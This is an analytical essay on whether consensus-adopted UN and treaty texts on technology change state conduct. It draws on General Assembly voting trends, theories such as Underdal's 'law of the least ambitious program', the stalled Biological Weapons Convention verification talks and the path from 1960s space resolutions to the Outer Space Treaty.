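# What consensus-adopted international technology resolutions have changed in practice

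## What consensus adoption is and how its results can be measured

Governments often respond to a dangerous or fast-moving technology by agreeing on a text about it. They may agree, for example, that states should not attack one another's power grids through computer networks, or that satellite operators should clear dead craft out of busy orbits. Most such texts come from the United Nations or from meetings of the parties to a treaty, and most are not legally binding. Many are adopted by consensus, which means without a vote because no state formally objects. The best-known venue is the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and formal decisions are called resolutions.

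Diplomats and scholars disagree about whether these resolutions change anything. Some think a text that every government can accept will require little of any of them. Others point to soft wording that appeared years later in treaties and statutes. A third group thinks the wording matters less than whether someone with leverage is willing to enforce it. Judging between these views requires knowing how a resolution is adopted, what legal standing it has, and what would count as evidence that it worked.

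### How a text passes without a vote

One or more states, called the sponsors, draft a resolution, circulate it and hold informal meetings on the wording. A government that dislikes a phrase asks the sponsors to delete or soften it. Sponsors who want consensus have to take the request seriously, because any member can ask for a vote. Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026) describes one example, in which the United States pressed sponsors to weaken drafts that mention the rights of women and girls, sexual orientation and gender identity, or the International Criminal Court.

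A state that fails to change a draft's wording may still let it pass without a vote, or it may end the consensus on its own by requesting one. The Assembly's Third Committee, which prepares its human rights texts, had passed a yearly resolution on North Korea without a vote since 2016. On 18 November 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote because the draft mentioned the International Criminal Court. The committee approved the text by 95 votes to 14, with 58 abstentions. The United States abstained, and its ambassador said its assessment of North Korea's record had not changed. North Korea's ambassador had to ask the chair which country had requested the vote, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in *美, 北인권결의안 표결 요구하고 기권⋯ICC 조항에 반발*.

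Sponsors can also withdraw a resolution before the Assembly decides on it. According to the United Nations' *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*, this happened in December 2025 to the yearly resolution on coordinating emergency aid, which the Assembly had adopted by consensus for three decades.

When nobody asks for a vote, adoption takes a few seconds. In a United Nations transcript from 2026, the chair asks, "May I take it that the Assembly decides to adopt" the draft, and then announces, "It is so decided." Delegates may then explain their position, in that case for up to five minutes each. They can record how their government interprets an ambiguous phrase, or dissociate their government from a paragraph, which means letting the text pass without accepting that paragraph.

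States also object to individual paragraphs when there is a vote. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) describes the Assembly's adoption of a declaration on urban development in July 2026, by 148 votes to 2. Before the vote, Israel dissociated itself from a paragraph that mentioned territories under foreign occupation, and the United States objected to one against unilateral sanctions. Both then voted no. If they had let the declaration pass without a vote, those speeches would have been the only public record of their disagreement.

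Consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no member objects, not that every member agrees. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires consensus for some decisions about seabed mining, defines it as "the absence of any formal objection". A government that stays silent may agree with the text, but it may also be indifferent, absent, or unwilling to be the only one to object.

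The US State Department writes in its *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* that it is hard to infer specific positions from consensus resolutions. Yet in one of its statistics, the department counts every country as agreeing with the United States on every such resolution. In 2024 this included Venezuela and Afghanistan, which had lost the right to vote because they were behind on their UN dues.

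A recorded vote gives more information than adoption by consensus. The secretariat names the states that voted for, voted against or abstained. The text passes if yes votes outnumber no votes, but needs two thirds on questions that the UN Charter classes as important. Even this record has errors. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) shows Grenada as one of three states against a resolution on external debt, with a note that it had meant to vote in favour.

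Voting lets a majority pass a resolution without settling objections to it, as one case from the same list shows. The European Union proposed an amendment to a trade resolution, lost by 103 votes to 54, and then abstained on the resolution, which passed easily. Under consensus, the sponsors would have had to accommodate the EU or persuade it to drop the amendment.

### How often the Assembly still does this

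Until 2025 the Assembly adopted most of its resolutions without a vote. The State Department puts the normal share at 70 to 80 percent. The latest row below comes from a count of the entries in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026), which lists each resolution with its result.

| Period | Resolutions | Without a vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
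| 2022 | 335 | 246 | 73% |
| 2023 | 338 | 250 | 74% |
| 2024 | 342 | 247 | 72% |
| September 2025 to 20 May 2026 | 259 | 92 | 36% |

The periods do not match exactly, since the State Department counts by calendar year and the Swiss list stops some months before the session ended, but this cannot explain a fall of this size. The Assembly reached resolution 286 in July 2026. Even if it had adopted every resolution between the end of the Swiss list and that one without a vote, the share would have been only 41 percent. Resolution 286, the review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, failed to win consensus. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, notes that this had not happened to any earlier review since the strategy began in 2006.

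The change is sharpest in the Second Committee, which prepares the Assembly's economic and development texts. In the session that opened in 2024, the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions on that committee's recommendation and voted on eight of them, according to the United Nations. The following year, it voted on all 41 of the committee's resolutions. Votes also became more common in the Third Committee, where they were held on 41 of its 55 texts, and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, regretted that "almost all previously consensual resolutions have been called to a vote", according to United Nations press coverage of the session.

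Very few states caused this. Of the 41 Second Committee resolutions, 34 drew three or fewer votes against. The United States opposed 54 percent of the resolutions that went to a vote in 2024. In 2025 it opposed 90 percent, according to a Japanese count cited in News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). Its delegation told the Third Committee that it wanted to leave behind "bloated, ideological multilateralism", in a statement included in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025). The subject of a resolution hardly seems to matter, since even one on International Coffee Day went to a vote in March 2026, passing by 150 to 1.

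The pattern held in late November 2026, though it eased slightly. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the Second Committee voted on nine of 12 drafts at one meeting. At another, it voted on 12 of 13, including a text on AI governance that passed by 79 to 57, and approved a draft on the UN's development work without a vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Across the two meetings, the committee approved four of 25 texts without a vote. That share is low compared with 2024, but a year earlier the plenary had adopted none of the committee's resolutions without a vote.

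Most resolutions still adopted by consensus are routine. Half of the 92 on the Swiss list deal with the UN's budget and administration, the work of its legal committee, or individual non-self-governing territories such as Bermuda and Tokelau. Some technology resolutions are also still adopted without a vote, including those on cyber security and the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2025. The Assembly did vote that month on its resolution on the peaceful uses of outer space, which passed by 171 to 1.

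### What the texts are worth in law

Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the UN Charter allow the Assembly to discuss almost anything and make recommendations about it. Gaston notes that these recommendations are not binding. Consensus does not change that, because the Charter does not distinguish between a recommendation adopted without objection and one that passed narrowly.

There are exceptions inside the organisation. The Assembly approves the UN budget and makes appointments, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the UN General Assembly?* explains, and Article 22 lets it create the subsidiary bodies it needs. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1962 that some Assembly decisions can have "dispositive force and effect", meaning that they settle a matter rather than just advise on it. For example, a resolution can itself set up a commission of inquiry, whereas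 governments can choose whether to comply with a resolution that asks them to stop doing something.

The court returned to the subject in 1996, in its advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. It found that resolutions, though not binding, "may sometimes have normative value". They can be evidence that a rule of customary law exists, or that states are coming to believe that the law requires certain conduct, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Whether a resolution is such evidence depends on its content and the conditions of its adoption. The court applied this test to a series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Several had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and the court concluded that the resolutions did not show the necessary belief.

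Consensus adoption has some indirect legal value because it avoids the negative votes that undermined the legal weight of the nuclear resolutions. Governments can still make explanations of position, however, and a lawyer who wants to show that a government never accepted a rule will look at those first.

Technology texts also take three other forms.

An expert group's report is written by a small number of government specialists, who usually have to agree on it by consensus. In 2015 a group from 20 countries agreed on a set of voluntary norms, or shared expectations, for how states should behave in cyberspace. Such a report has no legal force, but the Assembly can give it some political weight. How much depends on the verb in the Assembly's resolution. In UN usage, "takes note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The Assembly went much further with the 2015 report and called on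 all members to be guided by it, although this was still a recommendation.

A review conference is a meeting, commonly held about every five years, at which the parties to a treaty examine how it is working. Its decisions are closer to law because the treaty itself is binding. A decision's legal effect depends on the treaty and the conference's rules. If the decision expresses the parties' agreement in substance about what the treaty means, anyone interpreting the treaty has to take it into account. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision adopted by consensus can express such agreement, but that consensus alone is not enough. Other decisions are only requests for cooperation. In 1986, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information each year about laboratories and disease outbreaks as a confidence-building measure, meaning a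 step to reduce suspicion. Governments generally treat this as a political commitment, which is a promise that isn't legally binding.

Technical guidelines tend to come from engineers and agencies, and a UN body then endorses them. The UN space committee's guidelines on limiting orbital debris, which the Assembly endorsed in 2007, state expressly that they are not legally binding. A national regulator can still make such guidelines binding on a licence holder under that country's law by copying them into the licence conditions. Incorporating a voluntary text into a treaty, statute or licence condition is known as hardening.

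### Breadth, depth, compliance and effect

Adoption is easy to observe and tells one little about results. Four quantities are worth keeping apart.

Breadth is how many of the states that matter accept a text. For a text on satellites or pathogens, those are the states that launch the satellites or run the laboratories. A simple vote count can overstate breadth. In November 2026 the Second Committee approved a draft on small island states by 182 votes to 1, but the single opponent was the United States, the largest contributor to the UN budget.

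Depth is how far the text asks states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Compliance is conduct that matches the text, whatever its cause. Effect is the part of a change in conduct that would not have happened without the text, or, put as a subtraction,

effect = conduct observed − conduct that would have occurred without the text.

Companies can comply fully with a resolution that has had no effect on what they do. Suppose ten companies fly delivery drones, and all of them already fit a device that lands a drone safely when it loses its signal, because their insurers insist on it. Every government then agrees a text asking drone operators to fit such a device, and a year later inspectors find one on every drone. Compliance is 100 percent, but the text has had no effect because the companies were already fitting the device.

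Suppose the text had also asked each of the ten companies to cut its night flights from ten a week to two, and suppose five did so purely because of the text while the other five ignored it. Compliance with this clause would be only 50 percent, but the text would have eliminated 40 of the 100 weekly night flights. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that a high rate of compliance with a treaty may mean only that governments promised what they already meant to do.

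The effect of a text is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Any estimate has to compare conduct after adoption with the earlier trend or with the conduct of states and companies that never accepted the text, or draw on what officials wrote at the time about their reasons. None of these methods is reliable on its own. Governments tend to agree on texts when opinion is already shifting, so conduct that improves after adoption may have been improving anyway. States that do not accept a text usually differ in other ways from those that do.

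The comparison is easier for some kinds of change than others, and easiest for new bodies and procedures. For example, states file yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention because a review conference asked for them, and it is hard to think of another reason for that particular form to exist. But a procedure can run for decades without changing what happens in a laboratory.

New national laws can be traced through dated records, drafts and sometimes a citation of the international text. A citation is some evidence that the text influenced the law, although a ministry may cite a UN resolution to support a rule it had already drafted. Changes in how operators such as satellite companies or fishing fleets behave can often be measured directly, but they may have commercial explanations instead, such as cheaper equipment, insurers' demands, or a company's fear of losing its satellites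 to debris.

The last kind of change is restraint by a government that wanted to act otherwise. This would be the most impressive result a voluntary text could have, but it is the hardest to establish, because a government's inaction does not by itself prove that the text restrained it. Researchers would need evidence that the government had the means and a motive to act, that it held back, and that the text played a part in the decision. Such records, if they exist at all, tend to stay classified for a long time.

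## The view that requiring everyone's agreement removes the substance

Sceptics of consensus texts usually begin with the adoption rule. If any government can block a text, the sponsors have to write one that the most reluctant government will accept, and that government will seldom accept a significant burden. On this view, better drafting and more patient diplomacy cannot help, because the procedure makes the texts weak.

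In a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave this argument its standard form and named it the "law of the least ambitious program". Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) identifies its three assumptions: that a decision needs the consent of every state it is meant to cover, that governments judge proposals by the consequences they expect, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Under these conditions, Underdal wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He accepted that persuasion, payment or pressure can sometimes move a reluctant government, but he thought the burden of proof would still fall on those who want to act.

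Environmental regimes often require everyone's agreement. In a database that Hovi and Sprinz cite, 47 percent of these regimes' formal decision rules required unanimity or consensus, as did 79 percent of the rules that negotiators followed in practice.

Underdal's law concerns what states adopt, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance afterwards may mean only that little was required. They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little, because states comply with most treaties most of the time even though violators are rarely punished. Downs and his co-authors replied that compliance with mostly shallow treaties does not show how the same governments would treat a demanding one. States can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties should need more enforcement.

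One of their examples was a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. A later study of environmental treaties, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, quotes them as saying that the plan "achieved consensus by eliminating any meaningful" restrictions on dumping.

The economist Scott Barrett had a similar worry about the Paris climate agreement, which 195 states adopted by consensus and which lets each state choose its own emissions target. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether consensus was possible only because the agreement requires very little of countries. In laboratory experiments that Barrett ran with Astrid Dannenberg, groups negotiating this way chose a collective goal that was weaker than would have been best for them. The members then pledged less than the goal required and contributed less than they had pledged, though governments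 may behave differently from players in a laboratory.

### Five states and one standard

A small example shows what can be lost by requiring everyone's agreement. Five states are negotiating cuts in some harmful activity, and the largest cuts they will accept are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units respectively. The text must set one standard for all of them. A state joins only if it can accept the standard, and a state that stays out cuts nothing.

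| Standard (units per state) | States that join | Total cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Under consensus, all five states must agree, so each cuts only 2 units, for a total of 10. The three most willing states could agree to cut 6 units each, for a total of 18, even if the other two did nothing. The strictest standard achieves no more than consensus does, because only one state will accept it.

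Much of this argument depends on holding every state to a single standard. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a bargaining model to show that the trade-off between breadth and depth follows from assuming that all members set their policies at the same level. If members can set different levels, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. In the example, all five states could sign a text in which each promised its own maximum, and the total would be 30. Even with a standard of 2 for everybody, the three willing states could make a side agreement at 6, which would bring the total to 22. Consensus on a weak text therefore does the most harm when it replaces a stronger agreement among fewer states, and much less when the two can coexist.

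### When the worst performer sets the harm

Adding up the cuts makes sense if a cut does the same good wherever it is made, as with greenhouse gases. Other dangers depend on the least careful participant. Smallpox could return from any country that had not eliminated it, so the eradication campaign had to succeed everywhere, including Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977. Economists call these weakest-link problems, a term from a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer.

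Suppose the same five states are now negotiating precautions at laboratories that hold a dangerous virus. They start from zero, and the virus will get out wherever precautions are lowest. A standard of 2, which all five accept, raises the lowest level from 0 to 2. A standard of 6, which only the group of three accepts, leaves the other two states at 0, so the world is as exposed as before. The same is true of every other standard above 2, so consensus gives the best of the five results.

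Few real dangers depend entirely on the least careful state. Better precautions in three countries make an escape from a laboratory less likely, even if two others remain careless. The consensus text also helps only to the extent that the most reluctant state improves on what it was already doing. That state may be reluctant because it is poor, in which case funding its laboratories would probably help more than any wording.

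### Barrett's case for the shallow treaty

Barrett's work on treaties offers another argument for breadth, which applies even where each country's cuts simply add to the total. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. In the later paper on consensus treaties, Barrett asks when countries should prefer broad but shallow agreements.

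The argument is that, without a world government to enforce it, a treaty lasts only if its members would rather stay in than leave. Members can punish a state that leaves or cheats mainly by reducing their own efforts, which hurts them too. If the treaty is large and demanding, they may prefer to forgive the defector, and a state that foresees this will defect. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved for a simple model that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way. The limit depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

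In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) somewhat relaxed the usual assumption about countries' rationality and found that they then often do better with a treaty that includes everyone. The treaty sets contributions to give the highest joint payoff compatible with full participation. Each country contributes less than would be ideal, but smaller contributions also make free-riding less tempting, so a milder, more believable threat is enough to prevent it.

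In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) compares a new model with Barrett's version of the argument, which also assumes that countries are identical, make no payments to one another, and play the game repeatedly. The only shallow treaty Barrett considers is one that every country joins. Finus drops the repetition and the requirement that every country join, and still finds that modest targets can be beneficial.

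The mechanism is easiest to see with numbers. In Finus's model a country's welfare is

π = B(x) − d × (emissions of all countries),

where x is the country's own emissions, B(x) is what it gains from them and d is the damage that each unit does to each country. A country acting alone emits until one more unit would bring it no more than d. A member of a treaty with n members also counts the damage to the others, and stops at αdn. If α is 1, members count that damage in full and the treaty is ambitious. A lower α makes it more modest.

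This example uses ten countries and one of Finus's two welfare functions, B(x) = b(ax − x²/2), with b and d set to 1. Each member then cuts its emissions by αn − 1 units, and a cut of y units costs it y + y²/2.

| Treaty | Cut per member | Total cut | What a member saves by leaving | What it loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious (α = 1), ten members | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 18 |
| Ambitious (α = 1), three members | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
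| Modest (α = 0.35), ten members | 2.5 | 25 | 5.63 | 5.65 |

The loss in the last column arises because the leaver stops cutting and the remaining members cut less. The ambitious treaty would be by far the best if all ten members stayed, but each gains by leaving until only three remain. The modest treaty keeps all ten, though only just. It achieves four times as much as the ambitious treaty does with three members, but still little more than a quarter of the ideal. A later journal article, Finus and Maus's *Modesty may pay!*, reaches the same general conclusion that modest targets can raise participation enough to make a treaty more successful, but not enough to reach the optimum.

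This seems to contradict the example of the five states, where the narrow group did better, but the two start from different assumptions. The five states differ from one another, and what each will accept does not depend on what the others do. Barrett's countries are identical, and each one's willingness to take part depends on how the others would respond if it left. Real negotiations have some of both. The model also does not support adopting a text that requires nothing, because the shallow treaty does better only because it secures a real contribution from every member.

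In practice, members must also be able to detect a defection before they can respond to it, and with biological weapons they mostly can't. Governments have been trying to change that by consensus since 1991.

### The attempt to verify the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Apart from the yearly returns described earlier, its parties have no regular way of learning what goes on in one another's laboratories. The Soviet Union joined the convention but still ran a large secret weapons programme.

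Inspecting for such weapons is hard because a fermenter that produces vaccine can also produce a weapon, a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days, and the convention allows defensive research on the same organisms. In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to sampling inside laboratories. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful.

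A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. By the spring of 2001 its chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had put together a compromise draft of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required states to declare certain sites, including high-containment laboratories, and some of their biodefence work. It would also have set up an international organisation to visit declared sites and investigate suspected violations.

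On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft and that redrafting could not fix it. Washington's main objections were that the protocol would neither catch nor deter a government determined to cheat, and that it could weaken some countries' export controls on materials useful for weapons. It also feared that visits would expose secrets of the American biodefence programme and of drug and biotechnology companies. The group broke up that August without agreeing even on a report of its work.

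In December 2001, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Other parties refused, and the conference adjourned for a year. The consensus rule, which had let the United States stop the protocol, now prevented it from abolishing the body meant to negotiate that protocol. Hovi and Sprinz regard this as a general limit on Underdal's law. If an existing arrangement continues until everyone agrees to change it, the state that most wants to keep it determines the outcome. In their example, Britain and others tried in 1996 and 1997 to restrict the powers of the European Court of Justice but failed because treaty changes needed unanimity.

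The Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) survives only formally. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that when the parties set up a new working group in 2022, they specified that it would not "supersede, supplant or change" that mandate. But the Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001.

### What the working group has agreed since 2022

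The new group works by consensus and covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The analyst Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that the conference that created the group was already removing substance. In its last week, successive drafts of a passage on reviewing new science became less detailed. The final version committed the parties to developing "a mechanism" and left its design to the working group.

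By late 2024 there was wide support for holding a special conference in 2025 to create two bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to organise technical assistance. According to CBW Events, Russia stopped the plan near the end of the December session by offering its own interpretation of the group's mandate. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, submitted a paper with the opposite interpretation, but the paper could not revive the plan because past practice required consensus at the special conference too.

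The parties had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but the group closed its December session without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). A further session in February made "modest progress" (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026).

The latest completed session, in August 2026, looked more productive. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports the secretariat's calculation that delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. The delegations settled the section on confidence-building measures and almost all the sub-paragraphs on what verification talks might cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* notes progress on the science body, including its annual reports to the parties.

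The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because delegations accept each paragraph provisionally and are not committed to any part of the report if the whole fails. In August, several delegations reopened passages they had accepted in informal talks, which visibly annoyed the chair.

The report would not create a system of verification either. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft recommends setting up another working group to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", a phrase that also appears in the 2022 mandate. The new group would adopt its own report by consensus and submit it to the review conference after next, which CBW Events expects in 2032. So 35 years after the parties first commissioned a study of verification, they had nearly agreed to hold another round of talks.

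Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, against a vast majority that supported the direction of the draft. In August, though, the United States was the odd one out on several points:

- It raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.
- It opposed language that would let the assistance fund take money from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors.
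- It alone declined to join a consensus on geographical and gender considerations in the selection of scientific experts.

Export controls divided the delegations along decades-old lines. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment or materials, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. One of the diplomats seeking a compromise on sanctions and trade restrictions spoke of "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, postponed some of the hardest questions, including what role consensus should play in the new bodies.

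The drafts also show the dilution that Underdal's law predicts. China had wanted the parties to endorse the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines for scientists. In the October 2025 draft, the parties "welcome" the guidelines. By August 2026 the verb was "acknowledge", Iran preferred "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence. India pointed out that contributions to the assistance fund were originally mandatory for all parties but had become voluntary in the search for consensus. Neither change proves that a majority vote would have produced something effective, but both weakened the text.

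The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate ends. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Whether a vote would have saved the protocol

The collapse of 2001 is the best-known evidence against consensus, but it is weaker than it appears because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the Ad Hoc Group had been able to vote and a majority had adopted Tóth's draft over American objections, the United States would have stayed out. The world's largest biotechnology industry and a very large biodefence programme would then have been outside the treaty. Inspectors could have visited laboratories in Sweden and Canada, but few governments were worried about those.

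Hovi and Sprinz report that Underdal added a qualification in 1998, that only pivotal states, those without which an agreement is not worth having, have a veto in practice. Voting removes the veto that the rules give every state, but not the one a pivotal state has because of what it controls. The protocol's supporters behaved as if they accepted this. They could legally have concluded the agreement among themselves in 2001, but they didn't.

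A defender of Underdal's law can argue that the need for consensus had damaged the draft long before July 2001. Over six years the negotiators had narrowed the visits and declarations to satisfy doubters, including the United States, and Washington then complained that the result would not catch cheats. This argument is partly right, but stricter inspections would have made the other American objection worse, because inspectors with more access would have seen more secrets. It is hard to imagine a text that would have met both objections. Major powers can be just as hard to persuade today. The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

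Russia's objection in December 2024 is much better evidence for the sceptics. It blocked a panel that would have reviewed new science and advised governments, which does not require access to Russian laboratories. The obstacle was therefore the adoption rule, not Russia's importance to the scheme. A majority could have created the panel in 2025, and it might have been producing reports by now, though it is unclear whether those reports would have changed anything in a laboratory.

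CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to raise the possibility of using a different forum. An obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they require. It has no article on technical cooperation, so nobody there could make a science body wait for agreement on a matching assistance body.

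## The view that agreed words later become law and habit

Underdal's law describes a text on the day of its adoption, which defenders of voluntary texts think is too early to judge it. They argue that a government that would refuse a binding duty today may accept the same words as a recommendation, get used to following them, and later sign a treaty that contains them. Their main example is space law, where principles that the General Assembly agreed in 1961 and 1963 became the core of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

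### Why governments start with voluntary texts

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as precise, binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply. Law is softer when the obligation is weaker, the wording is vaguer or the third party has less authority. A binding treaty with vague duties is therefore soft in one respect.

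Governments have several reasons to prefer the softer forms. Hard law takes longer to negotiate, because lawyers examine every word and parliaments may have to ratify the result. It also limits a government's freedom to act. If nobody knows how a technology will develop, a binding rule may later hurt a state that accepted it. A soft text lets governments try a rule, see how it works and tighten it later. But Abbott and Snidal see soft law as more than a step towards a treaty, since in some circumstances it is the better permanent arrangement.

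Governments can also promise more in voluntary texts than in binding ones. David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff reached this conclusion in a 1998 book on how governments carry out environmental commitments. A government that is unsure whether it can reach a target will promise less if failure would break the law. In one of the book's cases, ministers from the North Sea states promised in 1987 to cut the nutrients and dangerous substances entering the water by about half by 1995. Existing commissions with binding powers had moved more slowly on the same pollution. Most of the states missed the target for nitrogen, but as with the drone companies' night flights, low compliance does not rule out a large effect.

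The same book covers a voluntary scheme, begun in 1989, that let governments refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals. In 1998, governments turned the scheme into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention.

This finding about what voluntary texts can do has limits. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, which cites the book, points out that making an agreement binding can lead governments to promise either more or less. They may promise more because they are more confident that others will do their share. Victor later warned in *Enforcing International Law* that the evidence for relying on soft enforcement was misleading and did not apply to global warming.

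A recommendation can become a habit when repetition creates an expectation. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, give the example of people who meet in the same room for a week. They sit more or less at random on the first day, but by the end of the week everyone thinks of the chairs as "Jane's seat" or "Joe's seat", though nobody proposed assigning them.

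Most norms that matter for regulation take more work. Somebody has to define a problem, propose a rule and win support for it, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. Finnemore and Hollis describe three tools for this: incentives, persuasion, and socialization, which works through a state's relationships with the group it belongs to. If enough states accept the rule, others may follow quickly. Scholars call this a cascade, but social scientists are poor at predicting when one will happen.

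Even an insincere promise can matter. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which were not legally binding, the Soviet Union accepted language on human rights that it did not intend to honour. Activists then used that language against it, and Helsinki Watch, later Human Rights Watch, grew out of their effort. The Carnegie Council article credits much of this to the regular review conferences, which gave activists something to organise around. It is hard to say how much the accords contributed to later change in the Soviet bloc, because so much else was happening there.

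Finnemore and Hollis do not promise that the process works, and say that failure may even be the usual outcome. Habit can also preserve a poor rule. For example, network engineers kept using a device-management protocol because it was familiar, although others did the same job with fewer security flaws.

### From the first resolution to the Outer Space Treaty

The first text on space was the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space*, which passed without a vote on 20 December 1961, four years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1. It commended two principles to states "for their guidance": that international law applies in space, and that space and celestial bodies are free for all to explore and not open to national appropriation. It also called on states to report their launches promptly and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry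 of them, but it did not specify what a report should contain.

In October 1963 the Assembly welcomed statements by the United States and the Soviet Union that they would not station nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all other states to refrain as well. In December it adopted, again without a vote, the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963). The declaration repeated the 1961 principles and added others on matters such as liability for damage and the return of astronauts.

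One clause in the Declaration settled a dispute over private companies in space. The Soviet Union had wanted only governments to operate there, while the United States had just created a private satellite company, Comsat. The compromise allows private operators but makes each state responsible for its own, and requires the state to authorise and continuously supervise them.

The United States had insisted on resolutions rather than a treaty. Cheng (1997), in *The 1967 Space Treaty*, writes that it changed its mind because it feared the Soviet Union might reach the Moon first. In May 1966 it called for a treaty to stop any nation from claiming sovereignty there. The Assembly approved the text on 19 December 1966, and the treaty came into force in October 1967.

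The Outer Space Treaty's preamble recalls both resolutions of 1963, and many of its articles follow their wording closely, as a comparison with the treaty text in the United Nations' *Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2002) shows.

| Subject | Earlier resolution | Article of the treaty | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No national claims | 1961 and December 1963 | II | Almost nothing |
| Benefit of all | December 1963 | I | "All mankind" became "all countries"; new freedom of scientific investigation |
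| No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | October 1963 | IV, first paragraph | A call to refrain became a binding undertaking |
| Responsibility for private operators | December 1963 | VI | Almost nothing |
| Liability for damage | December 1963 | VII | Owed only to other parties; the Declaration covered any foreign state |
| Help for astronauts | December 1963 | V | New duty to report dangers to astronauts |
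| Consultation before harmful activities | December 1963 | IX | New duty to avoid harmful contamination |
| Reporting launches | 1961 | None that requires registration | Article VIII refers to registries; Article XI asks for information where "feasible and practicable" |
| Only peaceful uses of the Moon | None | IV, second paragraph | New |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | None | XII | New |

Cheng considers Article IV the only important provision that was not already in the Declaration. Its first paragraph came from the October resolution, so if Cheng is right, the only major new rule was the second paragraph, which bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

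The registry took longer to become law. A separate convention, in force since 1976, required its parties to register space objects. According to Di Pippo's *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General* (2016), the convention's list of required details drew on what states had been reporting voluntarily for 15 years, which reflected common practices, "though not necessarily best". States could move to the new system with little change to their routine, much as Finnemore and Hollis would expect.

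### Whether a resolution can make law at once

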